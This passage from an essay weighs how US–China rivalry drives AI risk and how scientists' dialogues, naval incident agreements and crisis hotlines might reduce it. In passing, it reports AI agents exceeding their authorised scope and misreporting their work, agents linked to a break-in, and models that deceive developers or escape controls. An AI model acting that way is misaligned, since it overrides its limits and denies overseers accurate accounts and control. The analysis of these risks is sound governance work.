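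In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its main model. The company said the update wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 17 November. A day later, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow its releases.

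Anthropic stopped some work too. It announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, where its models practise tasks, for several weeks.

None of these decisions depended on a deal with Beijing. In late September the two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI accidents to each other, but it doesn't require anyone to slow down.

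### Companies or countries

Much of the pressure on OpenAI in these months came from another American company, Anthropic, with which Bloomberg describes a "heated battle" for business customers. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock-market debut and said the model had beaten Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. Better relations with China would not have changed the date of that debut. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*, a newsletter issue on the slowdown, says that "the point is not to stop progress" and describes a business at an inflection point.

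Anthropic's rules changed under similar pressure. It had promised to pause training if a model became too capable for the company to control. In February 2026, five months before the break-in, it withdrew that unconditional promise. The reasoning Axios quotes starts from the case of one developer pausing alone to add safety measures. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That competitor could just as well be OpenAI as a Chinese company, so a US–China settlement that left OpenAI free to race would not remove Anthropic's reason for the change.

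Commercial competition speeds up training, but it can also reward caution. Business customers don't want an agent that exceeds its authority and gives a poor account of what it did, so OpenAI may have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly as ordinary quality control. If so, the decision is weak evidence that OpenAI will make sacrifices for safety.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, offers a different reason for speed. He argues that the strongest case for quickly training much smarter models is the need for defences against other AI, though he also calls racing ahead at all costs absurd (quoted in Willison, 2026). That need would remain after a truce with China as long as anyone else was building dangerous systems, but it would weaken if the truce covered the systems that OpenAI most wants to defend against.

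A list of company decisions leaves out the effect of state rivalry on regulation. The Trump administration resists regulation partly by citing competition with China. A law requiring every American laboratory to pause under the same conditions would address much of Anthropic's worry about stopping alone. If fear of China prevents such a law, state rivalry is partly responsible for the harm from commercial rivalry. If officials would resist regulation anyway, easing tension would remove one of their arguments but change little else. Their speeches can't settle which is true, since politicians can use the argument sincerely or for convenience.

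A more basic difficulty is that separating two causes requires one to change while the other stays the same. In August 2026 OpenAI faced both American competitors and a US–China rivalry, and it still paused. That suggests neither pressure was strong enough to prevent a two-week stop, but it doesn't show which was stronger. The commercial evidence above shows only which pressure is more visible.

### What a leader can afford

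A sceptic could accept every fact about the pauses and still think state rivalry drives most of the risk. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where everyone's capability is public, a leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.2, and either doubling the lead or halving enmity raises it to 0.4. An observer who sees only that the leader has become more careful can't tell which happened. OpenAI might have paused because it was comfortably ahead, while the rivalry remained as dangerous as ever.

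The length of the pauses fits this explanation. Suppose an American company was six months ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor. A two-week pause would use up about 8 percent of that lead, and the 11 days in September another 6 percent. A six-month pause would use up all of it. A company could therefore be willing to stop for two weeks but never for six months. Using part of a lead to pause is a small version of what Aschenbrenner hoped a leading country would do.

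The explanation works less well for commercial rivals, which were much closer together. If OpenAI and Anthropic were level, either could lose its position in two weeks. But Anthropic was holding back some of its training during the summer, so OpenAI stood to lose less by pausing, and each company could benefit from the other's trouble without a treaty.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows the full cost of its pause. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is tiny for a company that was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion by November. That estimate leaves out delayed research and lost sales, which may have cost far more, so it is hard to say whether the pause was a large sacrifice for OpenAI or a convenient choice.

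The February policy change supports the sceptic. If Semafor's report is right, Anthropic's rule for when to pause now depends partly on the size of its lead. Under such a rule, a company would pause when it is well ahead but not when a rival is catching up. A few weeks of caution by today's leaders are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a Chinese laboratory drew level. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the US–China race will intensify as AI approaches artificial general intelligence. If it does, rivalry could account for a larger share of the risk in 2030 than it did in 2026.

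### Why no exact share follows

Even perfect knowledge of each company's motives would not settle the attributable share, because the effects of state and commercial rivalry may not be additive. Take the invented 6 percent risk from misalignment again, and suppose it would fall to 2 percent if nobody were racing. If either kind of rivalry alone is enough to make developers rush, ending state rivalry leaves the risk at 6 percent, so its attributable share is zero. If developers rush only when both are present, perhaps because fear of China blocks the law that would restrain the companies, ending state rivalry alone lowers the risk to 2 percent. Its share is then two-thirds, and by the same reasoning so is commercial rivalry's.

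The 2026 record is compatible with rivalry driving none of these three risks or two-thirds of all three, and the comparison with direct work depends on which is true. If rivalry drives none of the risk, easing it would not reduce these risks, however well diplomats did. If it drives two-thirds, diplomats would need a proportional cut about 0.9 times as large as alignment researchers would.

Developers may be hurrying partly for reasons that have little to do with beating rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into discounting, a hazard externality and a contest. Discounting means that a developer values profits less the longer they take to arrive, so it would hurry even with no competitors. The externality is the danger a developer imposes on others, which it has less reason to avoid. Only the contest part comes from wanting to win,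 and it still has to be divided into rivalry between companies and rivalry between countries. The size of each part depends on the model's assumptions, as the value of halving enmity did.

The attributable share also concerns risk, and the length of a pause doesn't show how much it reduced risk. Two weeks spent on better monitoring might prevent a catastrophe or only delay it by two weeks. The work that OpenAI stopped mostly raised worries about misalignment and hacking, so its decisions give almost no information about whether rivalry makes engineered pandemics more likely or would help a small group seize power.

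State rivalry evidently did not make safety work impossible in 2026, since OpenAI strengthened its isolation and monitoring while both races continued. This is evidence against the view that direct work must wait for diplomacy, but it isn't enough to tell whether state rivalry drives 10 percent of AI risk or 60 percent. A months-long pause by an American company with a Chinese competitor close behind would be a much harder test than anything that happened that year.

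## Unofficial dialogues between Chinese and Western AI scientists

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the American and Chinese governments had gone more than two years without official talks on AI. Scientists, scholars and former officials from the two countries kept meeting during that time. These meetings cost little, so they are a good test of whether a small contribution can unblock progress between the two powers.

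Such meetings can influence governments in five steps. Experts reach a shared technical understanding, turn it into draft wording, come to trust one another, and take the draft to officials, who make it policy. If each step had a 60 percent chance of success, all five would succeed about 8 percent of the time.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first of these meetings in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Bengio, of Montreal, and Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell teaches at Berkeley, and Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. The Safe AI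 Forum, which began as a project of the research non-profit FAR.AI, organises the series.

| Date | Venue | Participants included | What they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | The four founders | Preventing unacceptable risks requires coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| March 2024 | Aman Summer Palace, Beijing | Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner | No AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, deceives its creators, helps build weapons of mass destruction or conducts cyberattacks |
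| September 2024 | Casa dei Tre Oci, Venice | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang and the former Irish president Mary Robinson | AI safety is a global public good that needs emergency agreements, safety guarantees and research on verification |
| July 2025 | Shanghai | Hinton, Yao, Russell and Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Developers should have to show that systems are safe, and states should set red lines that others can verify |
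| April 2026 | Royal Society, London | The four founders | States should treat AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat and work to prevent them |

The proposals became more practical over time. The Beijing group listed red lines, and the Venice meeting focused on enforcing them, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The Venice signatories wanted developers to show their own governments that a system would not cross the lines. States could pressure one another by opening their markets only to those that complied, as Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes. In London, the group proposed that governments and developers agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release. They wanted a legal compact because they did not think voluntary promises were enough.

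The subject also changed between Shanghai, where the scientists focused on AI that deceives people and escapes their control, and London, where they focused on terrorists and criminals using AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the scientists' forecast that such groups would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, even with very few resources. Misuse by outsiders is probably easier for the two governments to discuss, since neither wants it. But none of the five meetings focused on the danger of a small group using AI to seize power. That would be an awkward topic for participants who depend on access to the Chinese leadership, so this kind of diplomacy may do little about that risk.

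### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The other long-running effort deals mainly with war. In 2019, staff of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposed talks on AI and national security to Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. The center's founding chair, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister. She and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, led the talks from that October, according to the South China Morning Post. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) records that the two sides had met 14 times by June 2026.

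Several participants explained their methods in a public Brookings discussion, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, worried that if each side thought the other didn't understand how AI can fail, both would cut corners to keep up. So before the early rounds, each side wrote down its understanding of how AI systems fail and sent it to the other. This exchange was a direct attempt to solve Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

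The participants also played through imaginary crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, wrote scenarios about accidents that either country might have caused, so that nobody had to defend their own government. Later the organisers put Chinese and American experts on the same team.

In another exercise, the two sides compared their definitions of important terms. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher, gave the example of "meaningful human control" over a weapon. She thought it more useful to learn why the two sides defined it differently than to force an agreement. The resulting glossaries came out in August 2024. Brookings' announcement of the discussion, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, calls them "parallel."

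### How far along the chain the evidence reaches

The evidence is strongest for shared understanding, but nearly all of it comes from participants. Nobody seems to have compared participants' beliefs before and after a meeting. Bengio and Hinton were already warning of catastrophe in 2023, so the Beijing statement may mostly reflect whom the organisers invited. The Brookings–Tsinghua delegations also still disagree on some points. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, said his Chinese colleagues were more sceptical that artificial general intelligence would arrive soon, or at all. Someone who doubts that it is coming has less reason to slow AI development because of it.

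Both groups have published draft wording, but it matters only if an official uses it. Sisson wrote *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* alongside members of the Chinese delegation.

There is reasonable evidence that the contacts have lasted. According to the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*, six people signed all of the first four statements in the scientists' series, and Fu Ying has taken part in both efforts. Meserole attributes the lasting relationships to private dinners and an early decision to publish nothing for the first few years. They survived the pandemic and two changes of American president, although Xiao and Zhu admit in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that progress from 2019 to 2024 was halting. There is no public example of anyone using such a contact to calm a crisis over AI.

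The scientists also met senior Chinese officials after agreeing their statements in Beijing and Shanghai. IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", but the organisers don't name them or describe anything they did afterwards. An official loses nothing by being enthusiastic at a meeting, so this is weak evidence of influence.

The best sign that the dialogues affected policy may be the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China launched in early 2025 as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called this a significant victory for Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks, and an example of ideas about AI safety spreading between political systems without a treaty. The timing fits, because the Venice signatories had urged states to support such institutes a few months earlier, as AGORA's *Consensus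 Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* (2024) records. However, Britain and the United States had announced their institutes in 2023, so China could have copied them without the signatories' advice. Carnegie was also unsure how much influence the association had within China, and its analysis is not fully independent, since Carnegie's president signed the Venice statement.

### Who prepared the 2024 nuclear statement?

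In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If unofficial talks led to this statement, they achieved something that governments had not.

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American delegation to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said in the Brookings discussion that the two teams had already agreed on this principle. He was proud that the presidents had endorsed it, but he did not say that the dialogue was the cause. Andrew Forrest, the Australian mining billionaire whose Minderoo Foundation pays for the dialogue, went further and said the presidents' agreement came from the glossary. But the glossary had appeared only three months before the summit, and Forrest, as the funder, has an interest in believing that his money worked.

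The wording matches closely. The White House summary, reproduced by the American Presidency Project, refers to "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Brookings, in an event announcement, lists agreements on "maintaining human control over nuclear decisionmaking" among the dialogue's results. But the event took place two months after the summit, so Brookings could have borrowed the presidents' language. The idea was also already widespread. The American government had promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions.

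Evidence from outsiders suggests that Washington did not need persuading. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reports that, a year before the statement, the China specialist Bonnie Glaser said the White House wanted to discuss limits on AI in nuclear command with Beijing. China's agreement is harder to explain, since it had never made such a statement before (NHPR, *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI*, 2024). Fu Ying and her colleagues may plausibly have told their government that American experts sincerely wanted the same thing, but no Chinese official has publicly confirmed this.

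The White House summary credits the official dialogue on AI and the two countries' support for each other's UN resolutions, but doesn't mention unofficial talks. The omission is only weak evidence that those talks didn't matter, because officials rarely share credit and part of the purpose of track-two talks is to let governments deny any connection with them. On the public evidence, the unofficial talks probably made agreement a little easier. If they raised the chance of a statement from 70 to 80 percent, for example, they deserve credit for a tenth of a statement.

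MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the dialogue also helped lay the groundwork for the official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and an article in China-US Focus makes a similar claim about track-two channels in general. But in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Hass called the talks "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda. His account is hard to reconcile with these claims, because better preparation should have been one of the easier things for five years of unofficial meetings to achieve.

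### Pugwash and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wrote that cooperation between scientists and governments helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe during the Cold War (quoted in Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*). The best-documented precedent is the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957.

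One of their subjects was missile defence. Suppose a country facing 1,000 warheads builds a defence that can stop half of them. Its rival can restore the original threat by building another 1,000, and both countries will have spent money without becoming safer. The American physicist Murray Gell-Mann and the engineer Jack Ruina argued against such defences at a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964. Soviet leaders were not yet convinced, and in 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin still told President Johnson that missile defences were a way to save lives. But in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defensive sites with up to 100 interceptors per site.

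In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that contact with American scientists helped change minds in Moscow. Some of the Soviet participants held senior posts in the Academy of Sciences and could take the argument to their leaders. In that centralised system, outsiders struggled to get a hearing, but an idea that reached the top could quickly become policy. If China works similarly, having a few well-connected participants matters more than holding many meetings.

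Historians have good reasons to doubt that the scientists were decisive. The Soviet defences around Moscow were expensive and worked poorly, so Soviet leaders had their own motive to stop building them. The United States also decided in 1969 to build a rival system, which gave Moscow something to gain from a deal. Much of the testimony about Pugwash, like that about the AI dialogues, comes from participants.

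Historians study the scientists' discussions of missile defence partly because they ended in a treaty, so the example has the same selection bias as Ruhl's choice of the Nunn–Lugar Act. Pugwash scientists also spent decades discussing disarmament, while the two countries' stockpiles grew from about 6,000 warheads to more than 60,000. The missile defence treaty itself came eight years after the meeting in India. At that pace, the proposals that scientists first made at Ditchley Park would become a treaty in late 2031, which may be too late if AI keeps improving as fast as it has.

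### The size of the field

Both efforts are small. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue held fourteen rounds in less than seven years, and the scientists held five meetings in two and a half years, so each group met about twice a year. Xiao Qian said the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue could draw on nearly 30 experts in China and more than 20 in the United States. Four Safe AI Forum staff members signed the Venice statement, though the forum may have employed others.

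The two efforts also share a funder, the Berggruen Institute, a think tank founded by the investor Nicolas Berggruen. It helped host the Venice meeting and, with Minderoo, has paid for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. If either donor lost interest, much of this work might stop.

Other channels include one between the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. The two have agreed on a joint statement on biosecurity and AI, which NTI published. Funding for these dialogues is modest. Founders Pledge's grants for US–China dialogues on advanced AI averaged $130,000, and OpenAI probably spent at least as much on computing to investigate one break-in as donors give to all American backchannel diplomacy in a year.

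By that measure the work is very neglected, but extra money may not add much influence. Both governments will listen to only a few people, and those few already attend several meetings. Another $1 million might fund seven or eight more grants of the usual size without bringing in anyone else as influential as Fu Ying. It would probably do more good if it paid for staff to follow up a proposal with officials between meetings, since follow-up seems to be the weakest step in the process.

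### Influence, state control and leaked know-how

A common objection is that the participants have no power. David Edelman, a former American official who has taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks for seven years, largely accepts this. On the Brookings podcast he said unofficial (track two) talks can't offer better access than official ones and should aim to supply better ideas. Serving officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues", and they can drop an idea from outsiders without embarrassment. Hass added that progress comes in jumps after meetings that seem to achieve nothing. That may be true, but it makes failure hard to recognise, because organisers can always tell a donor that the next meeting will be the useful one.

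The companies building the most advanced systems are poorly represented in the scientists' series. The first four lists of signatories include an Anthropic researcher and leaders of the Chinese developers Zhipu and StepFun, but nobody listed as working for OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek. If commercial competition drives much of the danger, people at these companies are among those who most need to agree.

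Critics also worry that Chinese delegates, several of whom are close to the state, say what their government wants. According to a biography printed with an essay by Fu, she also chaired the foreign affairs committee of China's national legislature, and two signatories at Shanghai worked for a research academy under the industry ministry. In the Tsinghua collection, Xiao and colleagues describe China as repeatedly open to dialogue and call on Washington to change its mindset, which is close to Beijing's own position. But delegates with these ties could also carry ideas to the leadership. Edelman answers that the talks rest on mutual interest and don't require trust. aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, says that experts' published views are not official policy but help shape the debate inside China. Even a scripted answer gives American participants useful evidence of what Beijing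 is willing to discuss, though they risk mistaking it for a promise.

The last worry is that meetings leak know-how. A method that makes a model more obedient can also make it more useful, so a safety discussion could help a rival build a better product or weapon. At the Shanghai conference that followed the 2025 dialogue, Hinton proposed that countries research separately how to make AI beneficial and share only those results, according to Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. That works only where such methods can be separated from methods for making AI more capable. Former American officials defend the official talks on different grounds, arguing that Washington learns about China's advances and weaknesses from them (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*), though Beijing can learn about America's in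 the same way.

The most worrying leak would come from someone who knows how a leading company trains its models. Few such people attend, which keeps the risk low but also limits what the meetings can achieve. If organisers recruited more engineers from OpenAI and DeepSeek, they would gain influence over the people building the systems but would also need much stricter rules about what those people could discuss.

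## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and later crisis hotlines

Unofficial dialogues are meant to change what governments believe. Confidence-building measures have a more modest aim. The two sides remain rivals but agree on how to behave when their forces meet or something goes wrong. The best-known example is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed during the Cold War, and proposals for AI still borrow from it.

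In 1967 Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer *Walker* in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber making low passes over the aircraft carrier *Essex* crashed into the sea, killing the bomber's crew. *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait* (Chai 2003) lists three dangers in such encounters: a collision, a political crisis afterwards, and a local commander who mistakes a manoeuvre for an attack and opens fire. The United States proposed talks in spring 1968. Moscow did not accept until November 1970, and the two sides signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas on 25 May 1972.

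### Rules, signals and an annual meeting

Under the 1972 agreement, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), ships must keep clear of the other navy's formations, and a ship spying on another must stay far enough away not to endanger it. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights on their bridges. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft, and a protocol added in 1973 bans simulated attacks on non-military ships.

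Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans held out for general standards of conduct and won. Richard Moss, a historian at the Naval War College who wrote about the question for the U.S. Naval Institute, thinks fixed distances may now make sense, because radar and satellite navigation make them easy to measure and because a captain under orders to defend his ship has to guess what a fast, low pass means.

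Captains also got a code for telling other ships what they were doing. FAS's *Incidents at Sea* (2009) gives examples from a later American instruction, in which UY2 means "I am preparing to conduct missile exercises" and ZL3 means that the crew has received a signal but not understood it.

When one navy thought the other had broken the rules, it told the other's naval attaché in its own capital well before the annual review, so the accused navy had time to investigate. Both sides could bring photographs, charts and ships' logs to the meeting, and they kept the discussion out of the newspapers. The American navy had a rubber stamp reading "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY". The historian David Winkler, also writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, quotes an American diplomat who attended in the mid-1980s and heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had broken the agreement and would be punished.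 The diplomat had never heard of such an admission in arms control.

### Did it reduce incidents?

Chai reports more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 potentially dangerous ones between June 1982 and June 1983, a fall of about 60 percent. The later figure came from John Lehman, then Secretary of the Navy, who credited the agreement. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo 2012) gives the same two numbers but puts the fall within two years of signing. Chai's date is more believable because it is tied to a named official and a specific twelve-month period.

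The counts may not measure the same thing. A review of Winkler's history, the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, mentions over 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972. The book ends in 2016, so that is about seven a year, far below Lehman's count of 40 in one year. Depending on how an incident is defined, incidents either nearly disappeared or fell by a bit more than half.

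The timing also makes it hard to tell how much the agreement achieved. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, found that incidents dropped markedly from late 1968 through 1969, before any agreement existed. They rose again in 1970, starting with a Soviet exercise involving more than 200 ships. Redden and Saunders say both governments then wanted a deal because they feared that a clash could escalate, Soviet spy ships had become as exposed to harassment as American ones, and relations were improving. Any of these could have made captains more careful without an agreement, so the caution credited to the agreement may have come from the conditions that led to it.

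Better relations can't explain all of the fall, because Lehman's count came after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had ruined them. The most persuasive evidence is a handful of cases where a complaint led to a change. Lehman said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual meeting and it stopped. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) reports that the Americans in turn changed how they approached Soviet bombers. Later in 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, its navy obstructed American and Japanese recovery work. The American fleet commander recalled that he invoked the agreement and the harassment ended (*Trust Began with a Lie*, Naval Historical Foundation, 2016). These accounts come from American officials praising their own programme, but they at least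 describe how it could have worked.

The meetings also continued when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans counted eight Soviet violations around one ship, the *Harlan County*. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow in May. A legal adviser objected that the Soviets might then claim the agreement had lapsed, and that the meeting was meant to deal with violations. The Americans went, and their hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The Americans turned down lavish entertainment outside Moscow.

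The agreement did much less when a government wanted to frighten the other side. In November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol aircraft over the Black Sea, four months after the two navies had met to discuss violations. The agreement probably works best against recklessness that neither government wants, and that limit is a large part of the difficulty with China.

### American calls and Chinese silence

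The United States and China signed a maritime consultation agreement in January 1998. It set up regular meetings, but Redden and Saunders describe it as vaguer than the 1972 US-Soviet agreement and without its detailed rules. It also left out the signals. The Americans wanted procedures for ships and aircraft, while the Chinese wanted to discuss wider political and military disputes.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 70 miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea. The American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for eleven days. American diplomats spent the first hours struggling to find a Chinese official who would take their calls. The special meeting under the 1998 agreement did not happen until September.

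Over the next fourteen years the United States and China filled most of the gaps. They set up a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008, adopted a set of signals shared with other Pacific navies, and agreed rules for encounters between ships in 2014 and between aircraft in 2015. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States, and China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin.

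China's defence ministry explained at the time that Washington had not created a proper atmosphere for talks. Redden and Saunders had described this attitude a decade earlier, writing that Chinese officials treat good political relations as a precondition for settling military problems, whereas Americans learned in the Cold War to settle small problems despite large ones. Winkler adds that Beijing has repeatedly ordered its defence ministry to break off contacts, usually over Taiwan. He thinks an accord between two ministries carries too little weight in the Chinese system, and would replace it with one between governments, like the 1972 agreement.

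A less charitable explanation is that China wants the Americans to feel unsafe. The United States considers its surveillance within 200 miles of the Chinese coast legal and routine, but China considers it hostile. Redden and Saunders argue that China harasses American surveillance ships and aircraft to make the missions riskier, hoping the Americans will stop. A dependable hotline would make the missions safer and so easier to continue, which gives Chinese officials who want them to end little reason to answer it.

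Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline with China had rung for hours in an empty room. One possible reason is that nobody had permission to answer. An officer who doesn't yet know the leadership's position takes a bigger personal risk by saying the wrong thing than by letting the phone ring.

Each account fits some of the evidence. China's leaders had barely had time to choose silence as a policy in the first hours after the 2001 collision, so a lack of authority seems the more likely explanation. In 2023 the ministry publicly defended its refusal, so that silence looks deliberate. A duty officer with written permission to talk might have helped in 2001 but would have made no difference in 2023. The United States has also cut contact. In 1985 its defence secretary postponed the naval review with Moscow for six months after a Soviet sentry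 killed an American major in East Germany.

### What a useful channel needs

The two sides first need to agree on what counts as an incident. Washington and Moscow could complain to each other about dangerous maneuvers because both accepted that their ships would spy on each other. Washington and Beijing disagree about whether American ships should be in the disputed waters at all, so a meeting about how close a Chinese ship came to an American one turns into an argument about sovereignty.

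They also need named staff with authority to answer before their leaders settle on a position. That authority can be narrow, since an officer who may say only "we have seen it, it was not an order, and we will call again in two hours" could prevent a serious misreading. Regular practice makes such a call less strange, and the annual reviews gave Soviet and American officers practice on small matters. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make a similar case for AI in *Before the first AI crisis*, urging Washington and Beijing to get into the habit of talking before an emergency.

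The hardest part is giving states a reason to use the channel in a crisis. Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation was probably the main motive for the 1972 agreement, since a fight between ships could have ended in nuclear war. They found much less of this fear in Beijing, where officials regarded the risk from an incident as small and manageable.

Suppose a channel works only if all five conditions hold. If each of the first four holds 90 percent of the time, and both sides want to talk in one crisis out of five, the channel works in about 13 percent of crises. Perfect staffing, definitions, authority and practice would raise that only to 20 percent. If both sides wanted to talk in three crises out of five, the channel would work in about 39 percent of crises with no other improvement. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why better telephone links have done so little for the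 two militaries.

### Applying this to AI

Two sets of proposals cover most of the ideas in circulation. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (2021) covers military AI and suggests an incidents agreement for autonomous weapons, which can act without a person directing each step. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Sarah Shoker and colleagues, reports on a workshop about the large general-purpose models that companies build. The difficulties in the last column do not come from either paper.

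| Proposal | Source | Closest precedent | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents agreement for autonomous weapons | Horowitz and Scharre | The 1972 rules | Programmers must turn "keep well clear" into exact instructions |
| Marks showing how autonomous a vehicle is | Horowitz and Scharre | Signals between ships | A rival can't see whether the software matches the mark |
| Areas closed to autonomous weapons | Horowitz and Scharre | The fixed distances Moscow wanted | States disagree most about the waters where a ban would help most |
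| Crisis hotline | Shoker and colleagues | The defence telephone link | Officials may know less than the company involved |
| Shared incident reports | Shoker and colleagues | Complaints through attachés | A report may reveal what a model can do |
| Published accounts of a model's abilities and limits | Shoker and colleagues | Advance notice of exercises | Governments will keep military models secret |
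| Marks showing that AI made an image or text | Shoker and colleagues | Flags and hull numbers | Deceivers can remove the mark or use a model that adds none |
| Joint testing, crisis exercises and shared test data | Shoker and colleagues | Annual reviews | Testers may learn how to attack a rival's system |

A naval captain knows when another ship has hit his, but after an AI incident the evidence may be held by a private company that hasn't noticed it. OpenAI took nine days to connect the Hugging Face break-in, which began on 11 July 2026, to its own agents. If the victim had been a Chinese company and Beijing had called Washington on 13 July, an honest American official could only have said that he knew nothing about it. Because a liar would have given the same answer, the hotline might have made Beijing more suspicious for a week.

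In 2009 five Chinese vessels harassed the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*. Only one belonged to the navy, while two came from civilian agencies and two were cargo ships. Pedrozo points out that a navy-to-navy agreement does not cover non-naval vessels. Similarly, a channel between governments has little value if AI developers who cause an incident have no duty to tell their own government about it.

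It is also much harder to tell who is responsible for an AI incident than for a naval one. Warships carry flags and crews can photograph them, but an AI agent can attack through rented computers in a third country. If the attacker used an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, investigators who identify the model still learn little about who ran it. A Chinese model that attacks an American bank could be under the direction of Beijing, a criminal in Europe or no one at all. The 1972 reviews worked partly because both sides brought evidence of the same event, whereas AI investigators might need weeks to establish that an incident had occurred.

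Secrecy is another problem. Soviet officers gave away little by discussing a near-collision, since the Americans had been there. But when a model escapes its controls inside a laboratory, the rival may not know about it, and a government that reports it truthfully reveals that the model can escape and perhaps how. Governments will be tempted to report only what the other side has already discovered. A channel limited to incidents that cross a border would have this problem less often, because the victim usually knows that something has happened.

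Experience with nuclear weapons also favours starting small. In *Mitigating Miscalculation*, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) studied agreements in which states warn each other before missile launches. Modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries lasted, while broad and intrusive ones often failed because the members did not share enough interests. A first AI agreement might cover only attacks by runaway agents on computers in the other country. Each government would report an attack on a short standard form, giving the time, the systems affected and whether the attack has stopped. The agreement would leave out most of what people fear from AI, including a model that deceives its developer and a leader who uses AI against his own citizens. Kelly and colleagues note that American officials announced plans for an AI incident line just before the September 2026 summit. The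 two governments could use such a line to try this kind of agreement.

### The race continues underneath

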